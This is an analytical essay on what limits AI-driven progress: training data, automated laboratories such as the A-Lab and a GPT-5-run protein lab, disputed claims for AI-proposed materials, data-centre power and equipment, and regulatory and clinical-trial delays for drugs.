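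Better selection has helped more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed to reach a given score twelvefold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that large models may gain less, because large models can also learn from mediocre text, and strict selection leaves them less text.

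Developers can also reuse text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on new text, after which the benefit fades quickly. Too much repetition can make a model worse. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model repeatedly on a fixed collection of 5 billion tokens, and its predictions got worse after three passes.

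They then had a second model, of the same size and trained on the same collection, rewrite the documents as tutorials, tables, lists of questions or mathematical explanations. At every model size they tried, adding the rewrites gave better results than the best run on the original text alone. The rewrites can't have contained new facts, since the rewriter was trained on nothing else. They probably helped because a model trained on several versions of an idea is less likely to memorise the wording. In a separate experiment with an outside rewriter, a model trained on 32% rewritten text predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with a tenth of the computing, though it was slightly worse on average. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones.

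Reinforcement learning produces data in another way. A model attempts a task such as fixing a program, an automatic check grades the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

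In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own record of pretraining progress, measured in log-perplexity. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Anthropic's curve, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is also falling.

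Pretraining has not stalled for lack of text, although it might have looked that way for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the later gains: OpenAI fixed its problems with larger pretraining runs and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. More text, better text, rewritten text or better learning from each page could all lower the curve, so the curve alone doesn't show which of them eased the shortage.

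OpenAI also measured its models on a small sample of its own code. Code is plentiful and computers can check it, so the result may not apply to scarcer material. Chinese, for example, makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government has a plan for 2028 to build national datasets.

Villalobos and colleagues may still be right about when the text will run out, since the period they forecast has only just begun. They also suggested that artificial data and more efficient learning might keep progress going. There is now less support for reading their forecast to mean that AI would stop improving once the text ran out.

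### What artificial data can't add

Artificial data can carry information from three places: the data its generator learned from, rules that someone built in, and checks on the output. If 60 of 100 patients recover on a new drug, the estimated recovery rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A model trained on these patients could generate a million artificial ones, and an analyst who carelessly counted them as real would report a standard error of about 0.05 points. The real uncertainty would still be about 5 points, because no additional patient has taken the drug.

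Rules can supply much more data when they are complete. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games, because the rules of chess determine the position after every move and who has won. Physicists can simulate a spacecraft's path almost as reliably. Nobody has such rules for the human body, so simulating a patient can help researchers choose which drug to try but can't replace a clinical trial.

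Artificial data can also lose information. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes research in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lost rare cases. Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns only from 1,000 texts written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it.

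Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the original human text in every training set. Roberts and colleagues used only web documents from before 2023, to avoid AI-written text. That works for old knowledge, but text about new facts comes from a web that is now partly written by AI. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch, according to The AI Downside.

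### Robots and unwritten know-how

Robots had no equivalent of the web to learn from. People have written trillions of words, but hardly anyone has recorded how their fingers move when they tie a shoelace. Companies now make such recordings. According to 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, Mecka AI recruits ordinary people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair equipment, and supplies the processed data to makers of humanoid robots. The two-year-old company recently reached a valuation of $500 million. Simulation is cheaper and has worked well for walking, but cloth, cables and food are much harder to simulate. Human recordings don't transfer perfectly either, because a robot's hand has different joints and a camera can't measure how hard someone grips.

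Factories have a similar problem with their workers' skills. Smith's example in Noahpinion is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody at Zeiss could explain how the company makes them so smooth, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, some of whom don't notice they are using them. He thinks the same is true of rare-earth refining, where Chinese companies have spent four decades learning to separate very similar metals cheaply.

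Smith suggests that American refiners give their workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. AI could then propose small changes, and the refiners would keep the ones that worked. Recording should capture movements, timings and temperatures well, but it would be worse at capturing what a worker notices, such as a smell or a change of colour, or what the worker would do in an emergency that was never recorded.

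People can put some of that knowledge into words when asked. 姚 describes a project at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, in which specialists wrote eight rules for recognising one type of patient from medical records. They refined the rules against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand, and the resulting model was right 93% of the time.

A larger difficulty is that American refiners would be recording their own workers, and the tricks they lack are in Chinese plants. Zeiss has no reason to let a competitor record its workers either. A company that is behind would therefore have to rediscover most of the tricks by experiment, and small improvements are hard to detect. Suppose a plant's yield varies by about 2 percentage points from day to day, and a change raises it by half a point. The plant would need 128 days with the change and 128 without it, more than eight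 months in all, for that gain to be twice its standard error.

Sensors could shorten the test to 64 days if they explained three quarters of the daily variance, for instance by tracking the quality of the ore. The plant could also test ten changes in those 64 days, or nearly 60 a year, by switching each on and off in a different pattern, provided the changes didn't interfere with each other. If one in ten worked, the yield would rise by about 3 points a year, which is fast for a refinery but could still leave it years behind a competitor with a forty-year start.

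## Materials, equipment and the time experiments take

A refinery that needs 64 days to test ten changes still needs 64 days if AI thinks of the changes in a second. Physical work often involves such waits. Amodei estimates that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments years or even decades. Blekhman adds that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some mouse models of disease give useful results only when the animals are old.

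### Ten experiments in a row

Suppose a project needs ten week-long experiments, and researchers can't design each one until they have seen the result of the one before. The experiments take ten weeks whether one person or a million AIs plan them. If people also spend a week planning each one, the whole project takes 20 weeks. AI that plans instantly would cut this to ten, making the project twice as fast. Any further gain has to come from fewer or shorter experiments. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to get the same answer from, say, four experiments of half a week each.

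A laboratory can also save time by running extra experiments. If each experiment takes a week and has only two possible results, the laboratory can run both possible follow-ups alongside it. It then completes two steps in a week with three experiments, and a ten-step project in five weeks with 15. Completing all ten steps in a single week would take 1,023 experiments. Cheap automated experiments can therefore shorten a project even when no single experiment gets faster.

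This works only when the next experiment needs information from the last one. If the next experiment needs a physical product, such as a mouse from the previous litter, researchers have to wait. Amodei thinks many major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once. That would produce more discoveries a year, but each would still take as long as its own chain of experiments.

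A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, because the minimum time depends on the method, and researchers may find a faster one. But showing that a new method works also takes time. Before cultured cells can replace ageing mice in experiments, researchers must show that the cells predict what happens in the mice, and the first such comparison takes as long as the mice take to age.

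Some of the wait for experimental results comes from how laboratories are organised rather than from biology. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from the AI. He is probably right, and the example suggests that much of the usual delay can be removed. Some delay will remain, because it takes a year to observe a drug's effects on a mouse after a year.

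### How an automated laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the result to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mistakes are more serious here than in a chatbot, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people.

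The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders, the kind of material used in batteries. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers choose a target compound that calculations predict to be stable.
2. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of starting powders, and another model proposes a temperature.
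3. Robots weigh and mix the powders, and a robotic arm loads them into one of four furnaces.
4. After the sample cools, another arm takes it to be ground and scanned with X-rays. Software works out from the pattern of scattered X-rays which crystals the sample contains.
5. If the target makes up no more than half of the sample, an algorithm proposes a new recipe.

The algorithm records which pairs of ingredients react and what they form. If a new recipe would lead to a mixture that the A-Lab has already produced, the algorithm can skip the rest of that route. This cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%.

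The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and reported making 41 of its 58 targets. Recipes modelled on the published literature produced 35 of the 41, so the feedback loop accounts for only six. Slow reactions contributed to 11 of the 17 failures. Szymanski and colleagues made two more compounds by regrinding failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, options not yet available to the A-Lab's algorithm.

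OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built a larger loop around cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The dozens of possible ingredients allow far too many combinations to test them all. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to design plates of small reactions, each with four copies of 78 recipes. Software rejected designs that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how much protein each reaction had made. GPT-5 analysed the measurements and designed the next round.

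The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had serious errors.

People contributed more to this result than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and fixed solutions that were dispensing badly. Halfway through, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't show which change was responsible. The new recipe costs about $390 less per litre than the old one, and more than four fifths of that saving comes from using less extract and DNA. Smith and colleagues had fixed the amounts of both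 in the standard reaction, and GPT-5 contributed by finding other ingredients that got more protein out of them.

The six rounds of reactions, at 20 hours each, took five days in total, about 3% of the project's six months. The rest went on preparing plates, running them in batches, buying ingredients and solving problems. The last three rounds took only two months. More robots and better organisation could evidently make such a project much shorter before the speed of the reactions became the limit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that repeated rounds of experiments are the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and that automated laboratories can remove it. The Ginkgo project supports this for quick reactions in small wells, but provides no evidence about slow experiments such as those on ageing mice.

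Other laboratories have also become faster or more flexible. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in two hours by running them side by side, and a shared robotic laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 80 major instruments. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI agents that teach robots new procedures. The agents identify what a laboratory's robots can't yet do, write the missing skills, and practise them in simulation before people approve a physical trial. In one complete experiment, the robots made quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) in 96 wells. The agents can shorten the preparation for such an experiment, but the wells still spent eight hours at 60 °C.

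Newsroom America reported on 1 December 2026 that Amazon had committed up to $100 million to look for coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials in Lila Sciences' robotic laboratories.

### Experiments per day and discoveries

In June 2026 the A-Lab's robots were running rounds of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots often can't recover, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. The A-Lab's best-known result ran into a bigger problem than breakdowns when people disagreed about what the robots had made.

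Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each of the claimed compounds and concluded that none was new. Most of the problems came from what chemists call disorder, where two similar elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Disorder is common in real crystals, but the calculations behind the A-Lab's targets give every element its own positions. A predicted "new" compound may therefore be an idealised version of a known material. Chemists can't always distinguish the two with X-rays, and Leeman and colleagues found that the automatic analysis was not yet reliable enough to attempt this. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials.

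The A-Lab team's *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and rechecked the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding the evidence for four inconclusive. The critics have largely won the argument about novelty. The two groups still disagree about whether the A-Lab made what it was trying to make, although outside reviewers assessed the recheck. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends describing the result as the production of target compounds under corrected criteria, and concludes that physical experiments need audits and independent replication too.

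Faster robots make this problem worse. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 samples a week, of which ten are new materials. The software recognises all ten but also mislabels 5% of the other 990 as new, so it reports about 60 discoveries and only one in six is real. If a specialist can check 60 claims a week, the laboratory confirms all ten new materials. Making 10,000 samples a week would produce about 600 claims, but the specialist could still check only 60 of them and would confirm about ten new materials. If better software cut the error rate to 0.5%, each 1,000 samples would produce about 15 claims, and the same specialist could keep up with 4,000 samples a week and confirm 40 new materials.

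The protein experiment avoided this problem because its test protein glows green. A sensor could measure the brightness of each well and calculate the yield, with little room for argument. But a recipe tuned for this protein over 36,000 trials still needed work for others. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best recipes to make twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test clearly showed only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

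### Materials proposed by AI

Software can propose materials much faster than any laboratory can make them. Google DeepMind's GNoME, announced in 2023, predicted 2.2 million crystals, and the company listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Chemists' main database of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries. At the A-Lab's early pace of 58 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try making all 380,000. A hundred laboratories working at that pace could do it in about three years, but the work would show only which compounds they could make.

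Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's predicted structures by the time Google DeepMind published them. This is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but it covers only about 0.2% of the shorter list and doesn't show how many of the rest are new. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of the GNoME database and noticed the same problem with disorder as in the A-Lab's targets.

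Later systems, such as Microsoft's MatterGen (published in 2025), generate crystals with properties that a user requests, like hardness. To demonstrate MatterGen, its developers made one of the crystals it proposed, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed their measurements and found that the sample matched a material first reported in 1971, which was in MatterGen's training data. The software had missed the match because the known version was disordered, and because crystallographers can describe the same crystal in more than one way. The older material is also slightly stiffer than the one Microsoft's team measured, so requesting a hard material hadn't produced a better one.

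This one compound doesn't prove that MatterGen's other proposals were already known. But its developers chose to make this one, and a specialist had to examine the crystal structure by hand to find the problem. If every proposal needs that much attention, the number of people who can do this work will limit how many proposals can be checked.

General-purpose models have begun to do similar work. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether they can find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would let chipmakers stack memory on top of processors without overheating them. Seven models from 2026 found between 1.3 and 4 materials per run that looked promising in calculations. Only one material, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came with a plausible way to make it. Discovered Materials designed the benchmark around its own business and was still trying to make the materials.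 The result nevertheless fits the pattern of the larger systems, in which proposing a crystal is much easier than producing it.

### From a sample to a supply

The A-Lab makes samples of several grams, enough to build a small test device. A factory that produces 10,000 tonnes a year makes a billion times as much as a ten-gram sample. Before anyone builds that factory, engineers have to find out whether the material tolerates impurities, whether it keeps its properties when made by the tonne, and how long it lasts in use. Researchers can speed up ageing with heat or heavy use, but they have to check that these accelerated tests predict normal wear. Customers then have to test the material in their own products.

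Building the factory also takes time. US manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average, according to Körding and Marinescu in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*. However quickly AI discovers a material, someone still has to test it and build the factory. To save much more time, AI would have to shorten testing too, for instance by predicting which materials will fail when made in bulk.

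There is still no documented case of a material proposed by AI replacing a scarce one in large-scale production. One of the closest attempts came in 2024, when Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to narrow 32 million candidates down to 18. They made a battery electrolyte that needs up to 70% less lithium and showed that it worked in a prototype. The AI screening saved years of searching, but it didn't reduce the world's demand for lithium. Large-scale use could still follow, since little time has passed and the synthetic rubber of the 1940s also began as a laboratory product. So far, though, the evidence shows only that AI can speed up the search for substitutes.

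### Chips, memory and electricity

AI's own growth depends on physical inputs whose supply is among the slowest to expand. TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading supplier, said it had already sold all the memory it could make in 2026.

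Electricity is now at least as pressing. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, up 26% from 447 in 2025, and considers power supply a constraint on AI capacity. Most of the detailed figures on construction come from Sightline Climate, a research firm. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the firm counted at least 16 gigawatts (GW) of large data centres planned to open worldwide that year. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

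| Sightline's count | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Opened in 2025 | Nearly 6 GW |
| Planned for 2026 | At least 16 GW |
| Planned for 2026 and under construction in February | 5 GW |
| Planned for 2026 with no sign of construction in February | Up to 11 GW |

Sightline expected limited power, equipment shortages and local opposition to delay 30–50% of the large projects. It also expected 2026 to beat the record set in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Those expectations look optimistic beside Sightline's own table. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that began after February would normally open in 2027. Unless developers built much faster than usual, the 2026 total would be close to the 5 GW already under construction.

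There is no full count for 2026 yet, so nobody can say how much of the 16 GW developers delivered. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) still reported possible delays to as much as half of it. Gartner forecasts that data centres' power demand will rise by 28 GW in 2026, which is more than Sightline's entire list, so the two firms must be counting different things. Neither figure measures delivered capacity.

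Announced plans are an even worse guide. US developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before (Munis, 2026, *‘A bend in the trajectory’*). After the November 2026 midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned US capacity faced new political risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is about 32 times the capacity that opened worldwide in 2025, so much of it might never have been built regardless of the election results.

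### What AI can speed up in a data centre

A data centre can't open until its slowest part arrives. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and the largest took 144. These transformers reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that a building can use. Construction takes about two years, or 104 weeks, so if a developer orders the transformer on the day construction starts, the site opens after 128 weeks. If AI halved construction time, the building would be finished 76 weeks before the transformer arrived, and the site would open no sooner. Ordering the transformer 24 weeks before construction starts would let the site open 24 weeks sooner, even without faster construction. This is why developers now buy power equipment before they have a customer.

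Some shortages end much sooner. According to Penrod (2026), in *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, the equipment maker Hubbell reported that data centres' purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80% since 2025 and expected a shortage of electricity meter components to be over by the end of 2026. Existing production lines can catch up on small parts within months, while a large transformer needs a specialised factory and skilled workers.

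AI has helped most with the parts of the problem that consist of processing information, such as chip layout and job scheduling. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips in hours instead of weeks, although outside researchers dispute whether its layouts are better than those from standard tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. For a company with several gigawatts of data centres, that is worth tens of megawatts, gained without waiting for new electrical transformers. Better training algorithms have saved far more. But chips still have to be made in a factory, and a saving of 0.7% is small beside electricity use that grows by 26% a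 year.

Changing when data centres use power could free up more grid capacity. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Suppose a power line has 100 megawatts to spare except during 50 hours a year. A data centre that always needs 100 megawatts has to wait for a new line, but one that can pause its work for those 50 hours can connect to the existing line and lose only 0.6% of its running time. AI can help to predict the peaks and decide which jobs to pause or move to another city. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers are becoming more willing to accept such arrangements and to use technologies they once thought too unwieldy. Martucci also lists a shortage of skilled labour, and software can't yet do an electrician's work on site.

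Some large cloud companies now plan to generate their own electricity instead of waiting for the grid, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). But gas turbines are also slow to arrive. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them.

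## Institutions as a limit, and what AI can change

A developer with all the chips, turbines and transformers for a data centre still can't open it without permission to build it and connect it to the grid. An institutional limit is a delay or ban that comes from a rule or decision, or from the lack of one, so people could in principle remove it without new technology. How much AI can help depends on why the institution is slow.

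| Cause of delay | What is missing | What more intelligence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and staff time | Hours of skilled work | Draft, check and sort documents |
| Uncertainty about safety | Evidence | Predict harm and design better tests |
| Conflicts of interest | Agreement between those who gain and those who lose | Find cheaper designs and better deals, but also better objections |
| Legitimacy and accountability | A decision that people accept, from someone they can hold responsible | Little directly |

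Most delays have several causes. A drug regulator may take a year over an application because it has too few reviewers, the evidence is thin, and its officials would be blamed if the drug caused serious harm. AI might help the reviewers read the file in a week, but that would shorten only the time they spend reading.

### A city's water supply

Fukuyama's example of a city that can't get a good water system built is mostly about conflicts of interest. Residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear for their jobs, business owners don't want the streets torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

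Economists would suggest compensating the losers. Suppose a new system would bring benefits worth $100 million, cost $60 million to build, and cost its opponents another $25 million. The city could pay the opponents $30 million and still come out $10 million ahead. AI could help find such a deal, but the opponents will accept it only if they trust the city to pay after the pipes are laid. AI could also make their losses smaller, for instance by helping engineers replace pipes without digging up whole streets. Neither approach deals with the gangs, which requires a police force that isn't afraid of them.

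Fukuyama goes too far, though, when he writes that a superintelligent machine would have no way to overcome these problems. In 1993 the water utility in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, lost about 72% of its water to leaks, theft and unpaid use. Some fifteen years later it lost about 6%. Its director, Ek Sonn Chan, installed meters, traced illegal connections, dismissed corrupt staff and made powerful customers pay. AI could make much of the investigative work cheaper. But Ek Sonn Chan also needed foreign money, and political backing to cut off water to officials and soldiers who refused to pay.

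### Reactors and aircraft that worked

Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s but never switched it on, because 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so a more persuasive safety case might have changed the result. But even a correct safety calculation would not have helped if voters didn't trust it.

Paperwork also holds nuclear power back. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, spent about $500 million and two million hours of work on a 12,000-page application for its first design. AI can draft and cross-check such documents, and in 2025 Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool to do this. NuScale got its approval, but its first project was cancelled in 2023 after the expected price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour and too few utilities signed up. A cheaper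 application would have helped NuScale, but it would not have made that electricity competitive.

Supersonic flight, Amodei's example, is limited partly by a conflict over noise. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because sonic booms disturb people on the ground. The ban confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes. Partly for that reason, and partly because the aircraft used so much fuel, airlines put only 14 into service. Because the rule limited speed instead of noise, nobody could gain overland routes by building a quieter aircraft. In January 2025, the American company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban and set a noise standard. Better engineering can end this kind of conflict by removing the harm, but only if the rules let developers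 benefit from the improvement.

### Where a drug's ten years go

Drug development involves all four causes of delay, as well as time spent waiting for biological effects to appear. Phase I trials test a drug's safety in a small group, phase II trials look for signs that it works, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that successful drugs took about 10.5 years in 2011–2020: 2.3 in phase I, 3.6 in phase II, 3.3 in phase III and 1.3 in the regulatory process.

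Data from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, helps separate time spent waiting for biology from time spent waiting for people. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive, puts recruitment at 16.3 months in 2025. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* puts the gaps between trials at a total of 17 months for 2024, and the institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds three months for 2025. For a drug that goes through three trials in a row, the 126 months would divide roughly as follows.

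| Activity | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients for three trials | 49 | 39% |
| Gaps between trials | 20 | 16% |
| Regulatory process | 16 | 12% |
| Preparing hospitals, treating and following patients, analysing results | 41 | 33% |

The split combines different years and kinds of trial, so only the broad proportions are meaningful. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD Survey Finds Study Startup Cycles Remain Inefficient for New Sites* (2018) describes a survey in which preparing a trial took five to six months on average. The bottom row contains all the biological waiting after the last patient joins, but it also includes administration, so at least two thirds of the time, and probably more, is spent on things that people could reorganise. Development would take about seven years if AI halved the time in the first three rows, and about three and a half years if it eliminated that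 time.

Better computers haven't produced that saving so far. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* finds that recruitment for phase III trials lengthened from 13 months in 2008–2011 to 18 months in 2016–2019. According to Applied Clinical Trials, total clinical development fell to 8.9 years in 2024 and then rose to 10 in 2025. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes "Eroom's law", the pattern in which the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s. Over 60 years, that is roughly a hundredfold increase, while biology made great progress.

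*Timelines of translational science*, which examined 102 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014, is more encouraging for Amodei. Drugs that entered trials after the underlying science had matured spent an average of 8.5 years in them, compared with 11.5 years for those that entered earlier. The comparison can't show that knowledge caused the difference, but it fits the idea that people waste less time in trials when they understand the biology better.

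### Could trials take one year?

In his interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that AI would design drugs so good that trials might take one year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised that rate to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, but each drug could still take ten years.

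Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Drugs' effects in rats predict their effects in people unusually well, and 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. But companies have to show that a drug prevents fractures, and because fractures are infrequent, a trial needs 10,000–16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. The high cost is a plausible reason, though cheap and fairly effective older drugs must also discourage investors.

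Success and speed are less separate than Teslo suggests, because stronger drugs need smaller trials. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/(effect size)². If a trial needs 1,000 patients and recruits 50 a month, recruitment takes 20 months. A drug with twice the effect needs 250 patients, who could be recruited in five months at the same rate.

Safety requirements don't shrink in the same way. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. International guidelines also expect at least 100 patients to have taken a drug for a full year if it is meant to be taken for years against a condition that isn't life-threatening. So one-year trials are plausible for powerful drugs against diseases that respond quickly. But the whole process can't fit into a year for a pill that healthy-looking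 people will take for decades, unless regulators accept less evidence or a different kind.

Regulators could accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, this might be bone density instead of fractures. Teslo cites a study of cancer in which the type of cancer with more surrogate endpoints attracted 112% more private research spending. AI can look for such measurements, but she reports that the effort to qualify bone density took 12 years. Companies kept their trial data separate, nobody had much reason to pay for a measurement that everyone could use, and the regulatory process was slow and opaque. AI could analyse the combined data quickly once companies agreed to share it.

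A commenter on Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, objects that AI as capable as the best researchers might find much faster ways of getting the data, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. That may happen, and it would change every row of the table, including the bottom one. But researchers would first have to check the new methods against the slow ones, as with the cell cultures that might replace ageing mice.

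### How AI-designed drugs have fared

By late 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In its two main trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. It also completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for an existing drug of the same type, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027.

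Zasocitinib is a doubtful example of an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics simulations along with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the protein the drug blocks was already a known target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

The drug's phase IIb trial began in August 2021, according to the investors' blog LifeSciVC, so 67 months will have passed by the time the FDA decides. In phase III, the main result took 16 weeks to measure in each patient. Most of the time went on recruitment, longer safety follow-up, preparation and review, even though the drug is very effective and the disease responds quickly.

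Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has a stronger claim to the label because AI helped to find both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the work before human trials took about 18 months instead of the typical four to five years, so AI saved roughly three years at this stage. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. A phase III trial of about 320 patients began in September 2026, with main results due around October 2029. Phase I began in 2021, so human testing will have taken about eight years by then, and AI has not obviously shortened it.

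Other candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Overall, AI drugs have had an advantage in phase I trials but not in phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites success rates of 80–90% in phase I, well above the historical average, and about 40% in phase II, which is typical. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a 75% phase I success rate for AI drugs at small companies, no advantage in phase II, and too few phase III results to judge.

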